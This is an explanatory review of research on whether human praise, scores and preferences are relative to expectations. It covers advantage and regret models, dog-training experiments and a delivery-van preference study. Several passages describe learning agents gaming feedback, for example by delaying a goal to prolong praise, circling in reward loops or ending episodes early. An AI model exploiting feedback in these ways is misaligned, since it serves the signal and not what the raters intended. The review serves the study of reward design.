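# Whether human feedback is relative to expectations, and what that means for systems that learn from it

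## What it means for feedback to be relative

Feedback on a performance is relative when it depends on what the judge compares the performance with. A piano teacher will probably praise a first-year pupil who gets through a short piece with two wrong notes, but criticise a concert pianist who plays it in exactly the same way. Someone who heard only the teacher's feedback could not work out how good the playing was.

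Many AI systems learn from people's verdicts on their behaviour. A person watches a robot move, or reads a chatbot's answer, and responds with praise, a score or a thumbs-up. That response is *evaluative feedback*, and the person who gives it is a *rater* (or a *trainer*, if the person watches the learner and responds as it acts). Designers then adjust the system so that it earns better verdicts. How well this works depends on whether the verdicts reflect the behaviour itself or the gap between the behaviour and the level of performance the rater compared it with, called the rater's *baseline*.

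### States, actions and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience which actions bring good results. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its terms with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the picture on the screen. An *action* is a move the agent can make. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, such as points in the game, and the *return* is the sum of rewards from the start of an episode to its end. Many designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point now counts for more than a point later. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

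Reward alone is a poor guide to whether a move was any good. Montezuma's Revenge hands out points so rarely that most moves earn nothing. Jumping over a skull and running into it may both score zero at that moment, though a trainer would praise the jump and scold the collision. What separates them is what comes next, and two further quantities capture that. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy from there. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

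A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An action's advantage is therefore positive if its value is above that average and negative if it is below. Because the average depends on the policy, a change in policy can turn an action's advantage from positive to negative even if the game stays the same.

### Scoring one behaviour, or choosing between two

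Raters mainly give feedback either by watching a single behaviour and giving it a number, or by watching two behaviours side by side and picking the better one. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate fields of research. Christiano and colleagues made comparisons popular in 2017, using clips of one or two seconds, and found that people needed to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

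Somebody has to decide what a score of zero means, which could be "worth nothing", "no better than usual" or "I had no comment". A choice between two clips has no zero, and the rater can see what each clip is being compared with, so the baseline is less uncertain. Some uncertainty remains because the two clips often start in different situations, and a rater may judge each against what was possible from its starting point. A *preference model* is a formula that turns such judgements into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other, and the choice of formula raises the question of the baseline again.

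### Four hypotheses about what a rater reports

The simplest hypothesis is that a rater reports the reward itself, so an agent should collect as much praise as it can. Isbell and colleagues (2001) treated feedback this way when training an agent in an online chat room, as did Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) with a robot that people trained by voice and Pilarski and colleagues (2011) with a controller for a prosthetic arm. Pilarski's trainers could give +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent learned useful behaviour while the feedback was consistent and did worse when it was not.

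Knox and Stone made a similar assumption in TAMER, a method they published in 2009. They supposed that the trainer has a desired policy in mind and reports something like the action's value under that policy. Value includes later rewards as well as the immediate one, but it still doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves. For choices between clips, the counterpart of the reward hypothesis is that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. According to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from such choices, most existing work still makes this assumption.

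MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed instead that trainers report the advantage over the learner's current policy. They had found that people training a virtual dog judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Feedback that changes with the learner's current behaviour is *policy-dependent*. The proposal also fits what professional animal trainers learn to do:

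- They praise a good action less once the animal performs it regularly.
- They respond more strongly to a large improvement or decline than to a small one.
- They reward a mediocre action while it is progress, and punish the same action later.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would need direct access to the learner's policy to report an exact advantage. In practice, trainers estimate the policy from what they see the learner do, so the baseline is approximate and can be out of date.

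The third hypothesis comes from research on choices between clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people judge how far behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. For a single action, this shortfall is measured by the action's advantage under an optimal policy, which is never above zero because no action beats the best one. The *regret* of a clip is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed.

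Their simplest example is a task in which the agent loses one point per time step. The agent makes two optimal moves in one clip and two bad moves in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who added up rewards would have no preference. A rater who compared the moves with optimal play would pick the first clip, as most readers probably would.

The two accounts also differ on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but when a ticket does win, partial return favours the purchase and regret does not. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome. They also concede that their model assumes raters can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible when raters have little expertise.

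This hypothesis has gained support. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the hypothesis to language models, arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it is likely to lead and what better alternatives there were.

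The last hypothesis comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), who wanted one framework for everything a robot might learn from, including demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and the off switch. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, they treat praise and punishment specially because people give them "relative to their expectations". They read each verdict as a comparison between two whole courses of behaviour, the one the robot carried out and the one the person had expected. Praise favours what the robot did, and punishment favours what the person expected, even if nobody ever saw it happen. They attach a probability to each verdict, which allows for rater error. The baseline here is the particular outcome one person expected, and that expectation may come from watching the learner, reading a product description or seeing a different robot. The designer usually cannot see this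 baseline, and Jeon and colleagues warn in general terms that a wrong guess about the options a person had in mind leads to wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

Feedback is absolute only under the reward hypothesis. The other three hypotheses all involve a baseline, but they differ in whether it changes. Optimal behaviour is a fixed baseline as long as the task stays the same, so a shortfall from it is relative without being policy-dependent. People who use the term "relative feedback" often conflate being relative with being policy-dependent.

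### One decision scored four ways

A task with a single decision illustrates the differences numerically. Action a1 earns 0, a2 earns 6 and a3 earns 10. Because the episode ends after the decision, these rewards are also the action values. The rater sees the agent take a2 and has to respond.

Suppose the learner is poor and picks a1 nine times in ten and a2 otherwise. The value of its policy is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the advantage of a2 is 6 − 0.6 = +5.4. Now suppose the learner has improved and picks a3 nine times in ten and a2 otherwise. The value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, and the advantage of a2 is 6 − 9.6 = −3.6.

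| What the rater reports about a2 | Learner mostly picks a1 | Learner mostly picks a3 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | 6 | 6 |
| Advantage over the current policy | +5.4 | −3.6 |
| Shortfall from optimal behaviour | −4 | −4 |
| Difference from an expected outcome | praise, if the rater expected a1 | criticism, if the rater expected a3 |

MacGlashan and colleagues argued in a preprint of their paper that a reversal like the one from +5.4 to −3.6 can occur with any three actions ranked from worst to best. The middle action has a positive advantage when the learner nearly always picks the worst and a negative one when it nearly always picks the best. If the learner keeps choosing a2 a tenth of the time and shifts its other choices from a1 to a3, the advantage of a2 falls linearly and reaches zero when a3 makes up 54% of its choices. Praise for a3 also shrinks during this shift, from +9.4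 to +0.4, and would reach zero if the learner always picked a3.

At that end point the value of the policy is 10, and the advantage of a2 is −4, which equals its shortfall from optimal. Once the learner is optimal, raters give the same scores whether they compare its actions with its usual behavior or with optimal behavior. We therefore cannot tell from feedback on a highly skilled learner which baseline a rater is using.

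Changing one thing at a time can separate some of the hypotheses. If the designer adds a fourth action worth 20 that the learner never picks, the reward for a2 is still 6 and its advantage over the current policy stays the same, but its shortfall from optimal goes from −4 to −14. If the designer changes the learner but not the task, the advantage changes and the shortfall stays the same. The expected-outcome hypothesis is harder to isolate, because a rater who has watched a poor learner will usually expect a poor result. If the rater switches from praise to criticism as the learner improves, that fits both the expected-outcome hypothesis and the advantage over the current policy. Telling them apart would require changing what the rater expects without changing what the learner does.

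It matters whether people score actions or choose between them, because a shared baseline can cancel in a choice. In the same example, if the rater compares a3 with a2 and judges both against the same baseline, the gap between them is 4 whether it is measured in reward, advantage over either learner (9.4 − 5.4, or 0.4 + 3.6) or shortfall. The baseline cancels here because both actions start from the same state and end the episode. It does not cancel for the two clips from Knox's time-penalty task, and there the rival hypotheses predict different choices.

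### Taking one signal for another

Suppose raters report advantages over the current policy and the designer stores them as rewards. Early on, when the learner's policy is poor, it tries a2 and receives +5.4. Later it mostly picks a3 and receives +0.4 each time. If these scores are treated as rewards on a single scale, a2 seems far better than a3. An agent that maximises recorded reward would go back to a2 and lose 4 points an episode, even though no rater made a mistake. A designer who knew that the scores were advantages would use each one to make the action more or less likely under the policy at the time, and would never compare early scores with late ones.

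Part of the trouble is that feedback in current systems shifts while the learner trains. Bahrpeyma (2026) points this out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that add a helper reward to a task, and notes that the established guarantees cover helper rewards that stay fixed.

A fixed signal can also mislead when a task has more than one step. In a simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues, a standard reward-maximising algorithm received praise for each correct move and learned to delay reaching the goal, because the praise stopped when the episode ended. Treating shortfalls from optimal behaviour as rewards carries a related risk. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved that this is safe if the agent knows the shortfalls exactly, since the same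 policies come out best. But real learners only have estimates. If the estimates for the best actions are slightly above zero, an agent can gain by circling endlessly, and if they are slightly below, it can gain by ending the episode early, whether or not the raters wanted either.

Designers also have to choose one of these hypotheses when they write a program to stand in for human raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to generate its artificial preferences, on the grounds that preferences generated from partial return do not match human judgements. The trade-off is that its method compares whole trajectories, which makes it harder for the learner to work out which step led to the judgement.

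## Experiments on how people praise, criticise and rate

To test whether people judge a learner against its own past behaviour, an experimenter can hold one action fixed and vary what the learner did before it. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in the dog-training study behind their proposal that feedback reflects an advantage. Much of the case for policy-dependent feedback rests on that study, but its results support a narrower claim than the proposal.

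### The dog that took the long way round

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. They asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, the doctoral thesis of one of the co-authors, describes the layout. The grid had two rows of five cells. The goal was in the bottom right corner, the dog started one cell in from the bottom left corner, and two green cells of grass lay between them. The dogs used three routes, whose lengths follow from the layout:

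- A "bad" dog walked right, straight across the grass, and arrived in three steps.
- An "alright" dog began by moving left, away from the goal, then went up and round by the top row, which took seven steps.
- A "good" dog went up at once and took the shortest route that avoided the grass, in five steps.

The experimenters randomly assigned each participant a dog that they said earlier training had made "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them an example of how it behaved. Training then lasted three episodes. In the first two, the dog took the route that the participant had just seen. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route. The experimenters had programmed the routes in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog.

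After every step, participants moved a slider that started in the middle, at "Do Nothing". Labels marked praise and treats in one direction, and scolding and a mild electric shock in the other. MacGlashan and colleagues converted the position to a number from −50 to 50. They analysed only the response to the first step of the last episode, when every dog moved left.

| Group | Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
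|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The typical participant praised the step if the dog had been bad and criticised it otherwise. The three groups differed significantly (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple tests, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

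MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether each group's scores differed from zero. The steady group's scores were clearly below zero (Z = −3.15, two-sided p < 0.01), and so were the degrading group's (Z = −2.33, one-sided p < 0.05). The evidence that the improving group's scores were above zero is weaker. The Z of 1.71 is significant at p < 0.05 in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p of about 0.09. The group's mean is also well below its median, which suggests that most people praised the dog and a minority punished it quite hard. The difference between the groups is therefore better established than the claim that people reward a mediocre step.

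Neither MacGlashan and colleagues nor Wang reports how many people took part, but their statistics allow a rough estimate. A Z score of this kind is usually close to the mean divided by its standard error, which depends on the number of people. Working backwards gives about 15 people in the improving group, 18 in the steady group and 20 in the degrading group. The scores are skewed, so these figures could be some way off, but they suggest a study of around fifty people.

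With groups that small, we can conclude little from the lack of a significant difference between the steady and degrading conditions. The 7.5-point gap is about one standard error. An experiment would need roughly 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Wang's thesis describes the same experiment and is not a replication.

### Which hypotheses fit

To illustrate what each hypothesis predicts, suppose, with invented scores, that the dog loses one point for each step and five more for each grass cell. The bad route then scores −13, the alright route −7 and the good route −5, the best possible score. Suppose also that a rater who sees the dog step left assumes it will complete the long route.

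| What the rater reports about the step left | Improving | Steady | Degrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage over the earlier behaviour | +6 | 0 | −2 |
| Shortfall from optimal behaviour | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference from an expected repeat of the earlier route | praise | neither | criticism |
| Mean score in the experiment | +9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |

The slider has its own units, so only the signs and order of the scores are comparable. If raters reported the reward, or judged the step against any fixed standard, the three groups should have given the same score. Their scores differed, and this is the experiment's solid finding.

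Advantage predicts feedback better in the improving group but fails in the steady one. A dog that always moves left is following its policy, so moving left has zero advantage, yet participants gave that dog −18.3. Advantage also predicts the lowest score for the degrading dog, but the steady dog scored lowest. This second mismatch matters less, partly because the groups were small and partly because the two predictions are close together, since the good dog has lost only two steps while the bad dog has stopped trampling the grass.

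A defender of the advantage hypothesis could reply that "Do Nothing" was not the participants' real neutral point. If everyone's scores were about 18 points too low, the steady group would be at zero, as predicted. But then only the differences between scores would be informative, and learning algorithms that use the sign of a single score to make an action more or less likely would go wrong.

A two-part rule fits the pattern more easily. Participants may have marked the dog down for taking too long a route, as the regret hypothesis implies, and given it extra credit for progress. That would produce criticism in the steady group and, if the credit was large enough, praise in the improving group. But three averages are too few to establish such a rule, because almost any two-part rule could reproduce them.

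Judging against an expected outcome can also fit all three signs if participants expected the dog to improve. They may have done so, since they had spent two episodes training it. A steady dog that set off the wrong way again would then be a disappointment. Wang similarly suggests that a trainer who sees no improvement for a long time may become disappointed and start to punish behaviour that used to be acceptable. Nobody asked participants what they expected, so this explanation remains a guess.

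The improving group's scores are also hard to explain as exact advantages. When participants scored the step left, the dog had not yet avoided any grass. If it had then turned round and crossed the grass as before, the step would have wasted two moves and its advantage would have been −2. An exact advantage assumes that the learner follows its current policy after the action, but participants had never seen what a bad dog does from the corner. MacGlashan and colleagues argued in their preprint that a mediocre action can have a positive advantage, but they assumed a learner that already behaved optimally everywhere else. The participants who praised the bad dog must have expected better moves from it than its record justified.

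### Other reasons to praise a bad dog

The experiment shows that feedback depends on a learner's history, but not why. At least three plausible explanations do not involve calculating an advantage.

The participants may have wanted to encourage the dog. A trainer can think a step is poor and still praise it, hoping the learner will keep trying new things. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as a sensible strategy because it gives the learner a direction to follow at every stage. In that case, the score reflects what the trainer thinks praise will achieve, and two trainers with the same opinion of a step could give it different scores.

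Participants may also have applied a lower standard to a dog that the experimenters had called "bad". Wang compares this to school grades: a B pleases a student who usually gets a C, but not one who usually gets an A+. The label could produce this effect even if the participant had never watched the dog. The label, the example and the two earlier episodes always agreed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Including a dog that was called "bad" but behaved well would have helped to separate them.

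Participants may instead have been telling the dog what it still needed to learn. A dog that crosses the grass needs to learn to keep off it, and stepping left at least takes it away from the grass. The other dogs already avoid the grass but still need to learn a shorter route, so for them moving left is a mistake. The feedback would then change with the learner's policy only because participants were trying to teach each dog something different.

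This last possibility has the most experimental support. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked what people think a learner will do with a reward. A teacher might give treats as incentives, assuming the learner wants as many as possible, or as comments meaning "that was right", expecting the learner to work out what the teacher wants. Because the two kinds of teaching often look the same, Ho and colleagues looked for loops in which a learner could collect more reward than punishment by walking in circles. A teacher who thinks of treats as incentives should avoid creating such loops, but the loops do no harm if the learner understands treats as comments.

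Their task used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles. Each of 39 participants watched 24 separate dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid, and responded with a slider from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats).

A dog can walk in a loop by going up twice and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. If a teacher praises each correct move and the exit from the garden at +0.5, and scolds the other two moves at −0.5, the dog earns +1 per lap and never needs to enter the house. The participants' actual scores for this loop totalled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total.

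The participants did not seem to think that the punishments would deter the dog. In a later and longer article on the same research, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. They also calculated that a learner that gave later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones would have ended up in a loop with the scores from 38 of the 39.

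Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants to check whether the result depended on the slider mixing words with physical treatment. People might use the two differently, since praise sounds like a comment, whereas a biscuit is something a dog wants for its own sake. Half the participants had a slider with only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half had one with only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created at least one loop, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group, so the kind of response made no detectable difference.

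These results weigh against the hypothesis that people report reward, but they do not support the advantage hypothesis. The loops appeared even though participants saw a new dog on every trial and so had no past behaviour to compare it with. Feedback can therefore be unsuitable as reward even when it does not depend on the learner's policy.

Ho and colleagues also sorted the participants by their patterns of scores and found two main groups. In one, 15 people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. In the other, 16 people praised a dog for being on the path even when it walked away from the house. The remaining eight fitted neither pattern. An average over all participants would have hidden that many were applying a simple rule about which tiles were allowed. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they mentioned the path and the garden but not speed. MacGlashan and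 colleagues did ask for speed, which may be why their participants were harder on a detour that broke no other rule.

The simplest version of the communication account, like any fixed standard, doesn't explain the results of the dog-training experiment. If praise means "correct" and punishment means "incorrect", the step left is incorrect whatever the dog did before, so all three groups should have punished it. Ho and colleagues noticed this limitation in their own data and suggested adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows. The teacher would then give different feedback to learners at different stages. This version is compatible with policy-dependent feedback, but it gives no reason to expect the scores to equal an advantage.

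### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier observations by Isbell's group, which ran the chat-room agent, and by Knox's and Ho's groups that ordinary people, like professional animal trainers, gradually give less feedback as a learner improves. The advantage hypothesis predicts this decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues concede that fatigue could also explain it. They ran the dog-training experiment partly to find evidence that fatigue could not explain.

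Before the critical step, the improving group had given six responses, the degrading group ten and the steady group fourteen, because their dogs had taken routes of different lengths. Tired participants would probably have left the slider closer to the middle, where it started, and would have had no reason to switch from praise to punishment.

Fatigue is harder to rule out when praise only shrinks. Ho and colleagues studied this case by having 37 people train a single dog over eight "days" of at most six steps each. As in the other experiment, the program determined the dog's moves. The dog made only wrong moves on the first two days, then gradually improved, and was perfect on days six and seven. On the last day it walked the loop through the garden. Participants had to respond to every step, so any tapering would appear as weaker praise rather than longer silences.

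Praise for the correct steps on the way to the house fell by a small but statistically clear amount, about 0.03 per day on the scale from −1 to +1. On the last day, these steps still received about +0.65, and feedback over the whole loop totalled +0.67, with 24 of the 37 participants giving it a positive total.

Because two perfect days may have been too few for people to stop praising, Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 new participants. The dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop on day twelve. Praise fell by about 0.05 per day, and the correct steps still earned about +0.43 on day twelve. At that rate, it would have taken about nineteen days for praise to disappear. The loop's total had dropped to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

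If the feedback had been an exact advantage, it would have reached zero as soon as the dog became perfect and stayed there. The fading praise is therefore evidence that history matters, but the praise that remained is evidence against pure advantage. Participants also rated the dog's ability at the end of each day, and these ratings followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the shorter version and 0.93 in the longer one. The remaining praise therefore cannot be explained by participants failing to notice that the dog had mastered the task.

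They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The average correlations were 0.44 and 0.49, although the 2015 paper reported 0.85 for the shorter version. The lower figures matter for any theory in which people reward improvement, because a trainer who is unsure whether the learner has improved can't reward it accurately.

The averages also allow a rough check on whether participants were simply tired, which would have made them milder about everything. On day twelve, the three correct steps in the loop earned about 0.43 each, or 1.3 together. The loop's total was 0.19, so the other three steps, two of them in the garden, must have totalled about −1.1. The same calculation for the shorter version gives about −1.3. Praise for a correct step was therefore a third lower in the longer version, while scores for the rest of the loop were only slightly milder.

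The comparison is weak evidence because it involves different people. It also can't distinguish a trainer who deliberately weans a dog off praise from one who is bored with praising the same step for the seventh time. The two would give similar scores, but only the first would do so because they had decided that the step needs no more reinforcement.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tapering is also convenient, because a trainer who gives less praise as the learner improves has less work to do and doesn't need to announce when training is over. They used tapering to train a robot, but the trainer was one of the researchers, so those demonstrations are no evidence of what people do without being taught.

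All of these dogs followed a script, which makes the groups easier to compare but means that participants' feedback didn't change the dogs' behaviour. Ho and colleagues checked whether people noticed. In the shorter version, nobody gave the dog the lowest score for responsiveness, and the average was 3.45 out of 5. MacGlashan and colleagues report no such check. It would have been most useful in their steady group, where a participant might have criticised the same detour twice without seeing the dog change its route.

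Ho and colleagues also ran experiments in which the learner responded to feedback. Participants trained six different learning algorithms. Four were designed to collect as much reward as possible, and the other two used feedback as a clue to what the teacher wanted. In one version, the learners appeared as preschool children instead of dogs. Ho and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that people strongly tend to use praise and punishment to communicate, even though some of the learners could exploit this tendency.

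### Happiness, satisfaction and contrast

People also judge things they are not trying to teach, such as a meal or their own mood. Expectations also affect these judgements, which psychologists have studied for longer than they have studied feedback to software.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people to choose between safe and risky amounts of money, and every few rounds to rate how happy they felt. They tested 26 people in the laboratory and then 18,420 through a smartphone game. Their model predicts happiness after round t from three running totals:

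Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

CR(j) is the amount a person received by choosing the safe option in round j. If the person gambled instead, EV(j) is the gamble's average payout, and RPE(j), the reward prediction error, is the actual payout minus that average. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less, and the weights w show how much each part matters. This model explained people's ratings better than their total winnings did.

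The prediction error resembles an advantage, since both subtract what was expected from what happened. But the model also has a separate term for the expectation itself. For a single gamble that has just paid out an amount R, the last two terms come to

w₂ EV + w₃ (R − EV) = w₃ R − (w₃ − w₂) EV

High expectations therefore reduce happiness after the result only if surprise has a larger weight than expectation. If the two weights are equal, the expectation cancels out and only the result matters. If the gamble pays exactly what the person expected, the total is w₂ EV, which is positive when w₂ and EV are positive, whereas an advantage would be zero in the equivalent case. In this respect, the praise that Ho's participants kept giving to a perfect dog looks more like a happiness rating than an advantage. However, the resemblance is only in the form of the equation and does not show that the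 same mental process is involved.

*A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) proposed that customers' satisfaction depends on what they expected and on whether the product turned out better or worse than that, which Oliver called disconfirmation. A field study of flu vaccination supported the model. In this model, high expectations raise a customer's starting level of satisfaction but also make disappointment more likely, so a company that lowers its customers' expectations won't necessarily get better ratings.

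Ratings can also depend on what else the rater has recently seen, even if the rater expected nothing in particular. Parducci (1965), in *Category Judgment: A Range-Frequency Model*, proposed that people place an item on a scale by combining how far it lies between the worst and best items they have in mind with how it ranks among all those items. Suppose a rater sees five performances worth 0, 2, 4, 5 and 10 points. The performance worth 5 is halfway between the extremes and beats three of the other four. If both parts count equally, its position on the scale is the average of 0.5 and 0.75, or 0.625. If the performances were instead worth 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the same performance would still be halfway between the extremes but would beat only one of the others, so its position would fall to 0.375. On a scale from one to five stars, its rating would drop from 3.5 to 2.5.

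A contrast effect of this kind could have contributed to the dog-training result. Participants who had just watched a dog trample the grass twice may have judged any other move more favourably. But contrast alone should have made the degrading dog look worse than the steady one. The advantage hypothesis predicts the same order, and the experiment did not find it.

These studies make it more plausible that ratings of software depend on a baseline, but they don't show which baseline a trainer uses. Rutledge's participants were reporting a feeling about their own money, and Oliver's were judging something they had received. Unlike a trainer, neither group had a pupil whose behaviour might change in response. A trainer can have good reasons to give a score that doesn't match how satisfied they are. For example, they might praise a weak attempt to keep a beginner going, or say nothing about a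 perfect one because the lesson is over.

The difference is largest when a good performance becomes routine. A regular customer who gets the same excellent meal every week may well give it five stars each time, because it is still excellent. A trainer who follows the professional advice would by then have almost stopped praising an equally reliable dog. If a designer treats the customer's ratings as advantages, the learner will count each repeat of the meal as an improvement on the last.

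## Which model predicts people's choices between behaviours

A person who picks the better of two clips needs some idea of what makes a clip better, even though they don't have to decide how much praise a routine success deserves. A designer who wants to learn from their choices has to guess what that idea is. Knox and colleagues compared two guesses, partial return and regret, on the same set of human choices.

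### The two formulas

Both models give each clip a number and use the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), to convert the difference between two clips' numbers into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. The function equals 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 as x grows, so both models predict that people choose almost at random between nearly equal clips and almost always pick the better clip when the difference is large.

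If Σ stands for a clip's partial return, the partial return model is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(Σ₁ − Σ₂)

and the regret model is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

The regrets appear in reverse order because less regret is better.

Regret takes a simple form when a task is deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same result in a given state. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under an optimal policy. An action that earns r and leads from s to s′ falls short of optimal by V*(s) − (r + V*(s′)). When we add up these shortfalls over a clip, the value of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

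regret = V*(start) − (Σ + V*(end))

V*(start) is the most the agent could have collected from its starting point. The bracket contains what it has collected plus the most it can still collect.

In the task where each step earns −1 point, V* is minus the number of steps to the goal. Suppose two clips both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the agent heads straight for the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, the agent walks directly away from the goal and ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, whereas the regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

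Knox and colleagues give another example, in which partial return favours the worse driver. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so partial return favours the car speeding towards the wall. Regret also takes into account the situation at the end of each clip, so it favours the car that escaped.

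The models agree when two clips of a deterministic task start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, as in the earlier single-decision example. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relies on this kind of agreement when it labels whole trajectories by their total reward.

### The delivery task

To see which model matches people's choices, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either event ends the episode. Every other move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts another 1. Coins stay in place, but each one at most offsets the penalty for the move, so the van cannot raise its score by driving back and forth over a coin. If the van tries to enter a house or leave the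 grid, it stays where it is and the penalty for the move still applies.

The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to recognise and the best route to be hard to work out, as in many real tasks. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour.

The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, described the rewards as dollar amounts, and set the goal of making as much money as possible. Participants learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two rules, and then drove two episodes on the map used for the experiment. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. For each pair, they could choose either clip, say the two were equally good, or answer "can't tell", which the researchers left out of the analysis.

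Of 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 because of their answers to a survey about the rules. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe only the roughly one third of recruits who had learned the game and were paying attention. Removing people over the sheep clips probably didn't favour either model, because both predict a strong preference for avoiding sheep.

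Most of the data came from a first round of collection in which the researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree. This gives a sharper test, but the gap between the models could be smaller on ordinary training data.

### How well the models predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its average loss, where the loss on a choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person chose. For each model, they fitted only the scale of the rewards, then measured the loss on choices held out from the fitting. Raising e to the power of minus the average loss gives a typical probability per choice, in the form of a geometric average.

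| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Free weights on start, partial return and end | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but only by two or three percentage points per choice. Over all 1,812 choices, its total loss is about 85 lower, which makes the whole set of choices about e^85 times as probable under regret as under partial return. That ratio overstates the evidence, because each person made dozens of choices and these are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

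All the probabilities look low partly because some people called two clips equally good. The best possible prediction for such an answer is 50–50, which still gives a loss of 0.693. The model in the last row, which can reproduce either of the others by adjusting its weights, is a fairer benchmark. Partial return achieves about half of that model's improvement over a coin toss, and regret about five sixths. The researchers also tried assuming that a fixed share of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, but this improved none of the models.

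Regret adds two things to partial return, the value of the starting state and the value of the ending state. To check whether these values separately affect choices, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to choose the clip in which the value of the van's state rose more or fell less. The rank correlations were at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001) for the two partial-return differences with enough data to test. If people had only added up rewards, there should have been no such correlation.

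With the weight on partial return set to 1, the most flexible model had fitted weights of 0.94 on the ending value and −0.53 on the starting value. The regret model requires 1 and −1, and the partial return model requires 0 and 0. People therefore counted the ending value almost in full, but subtracted only about half as much of the starting value as the regret model requires.

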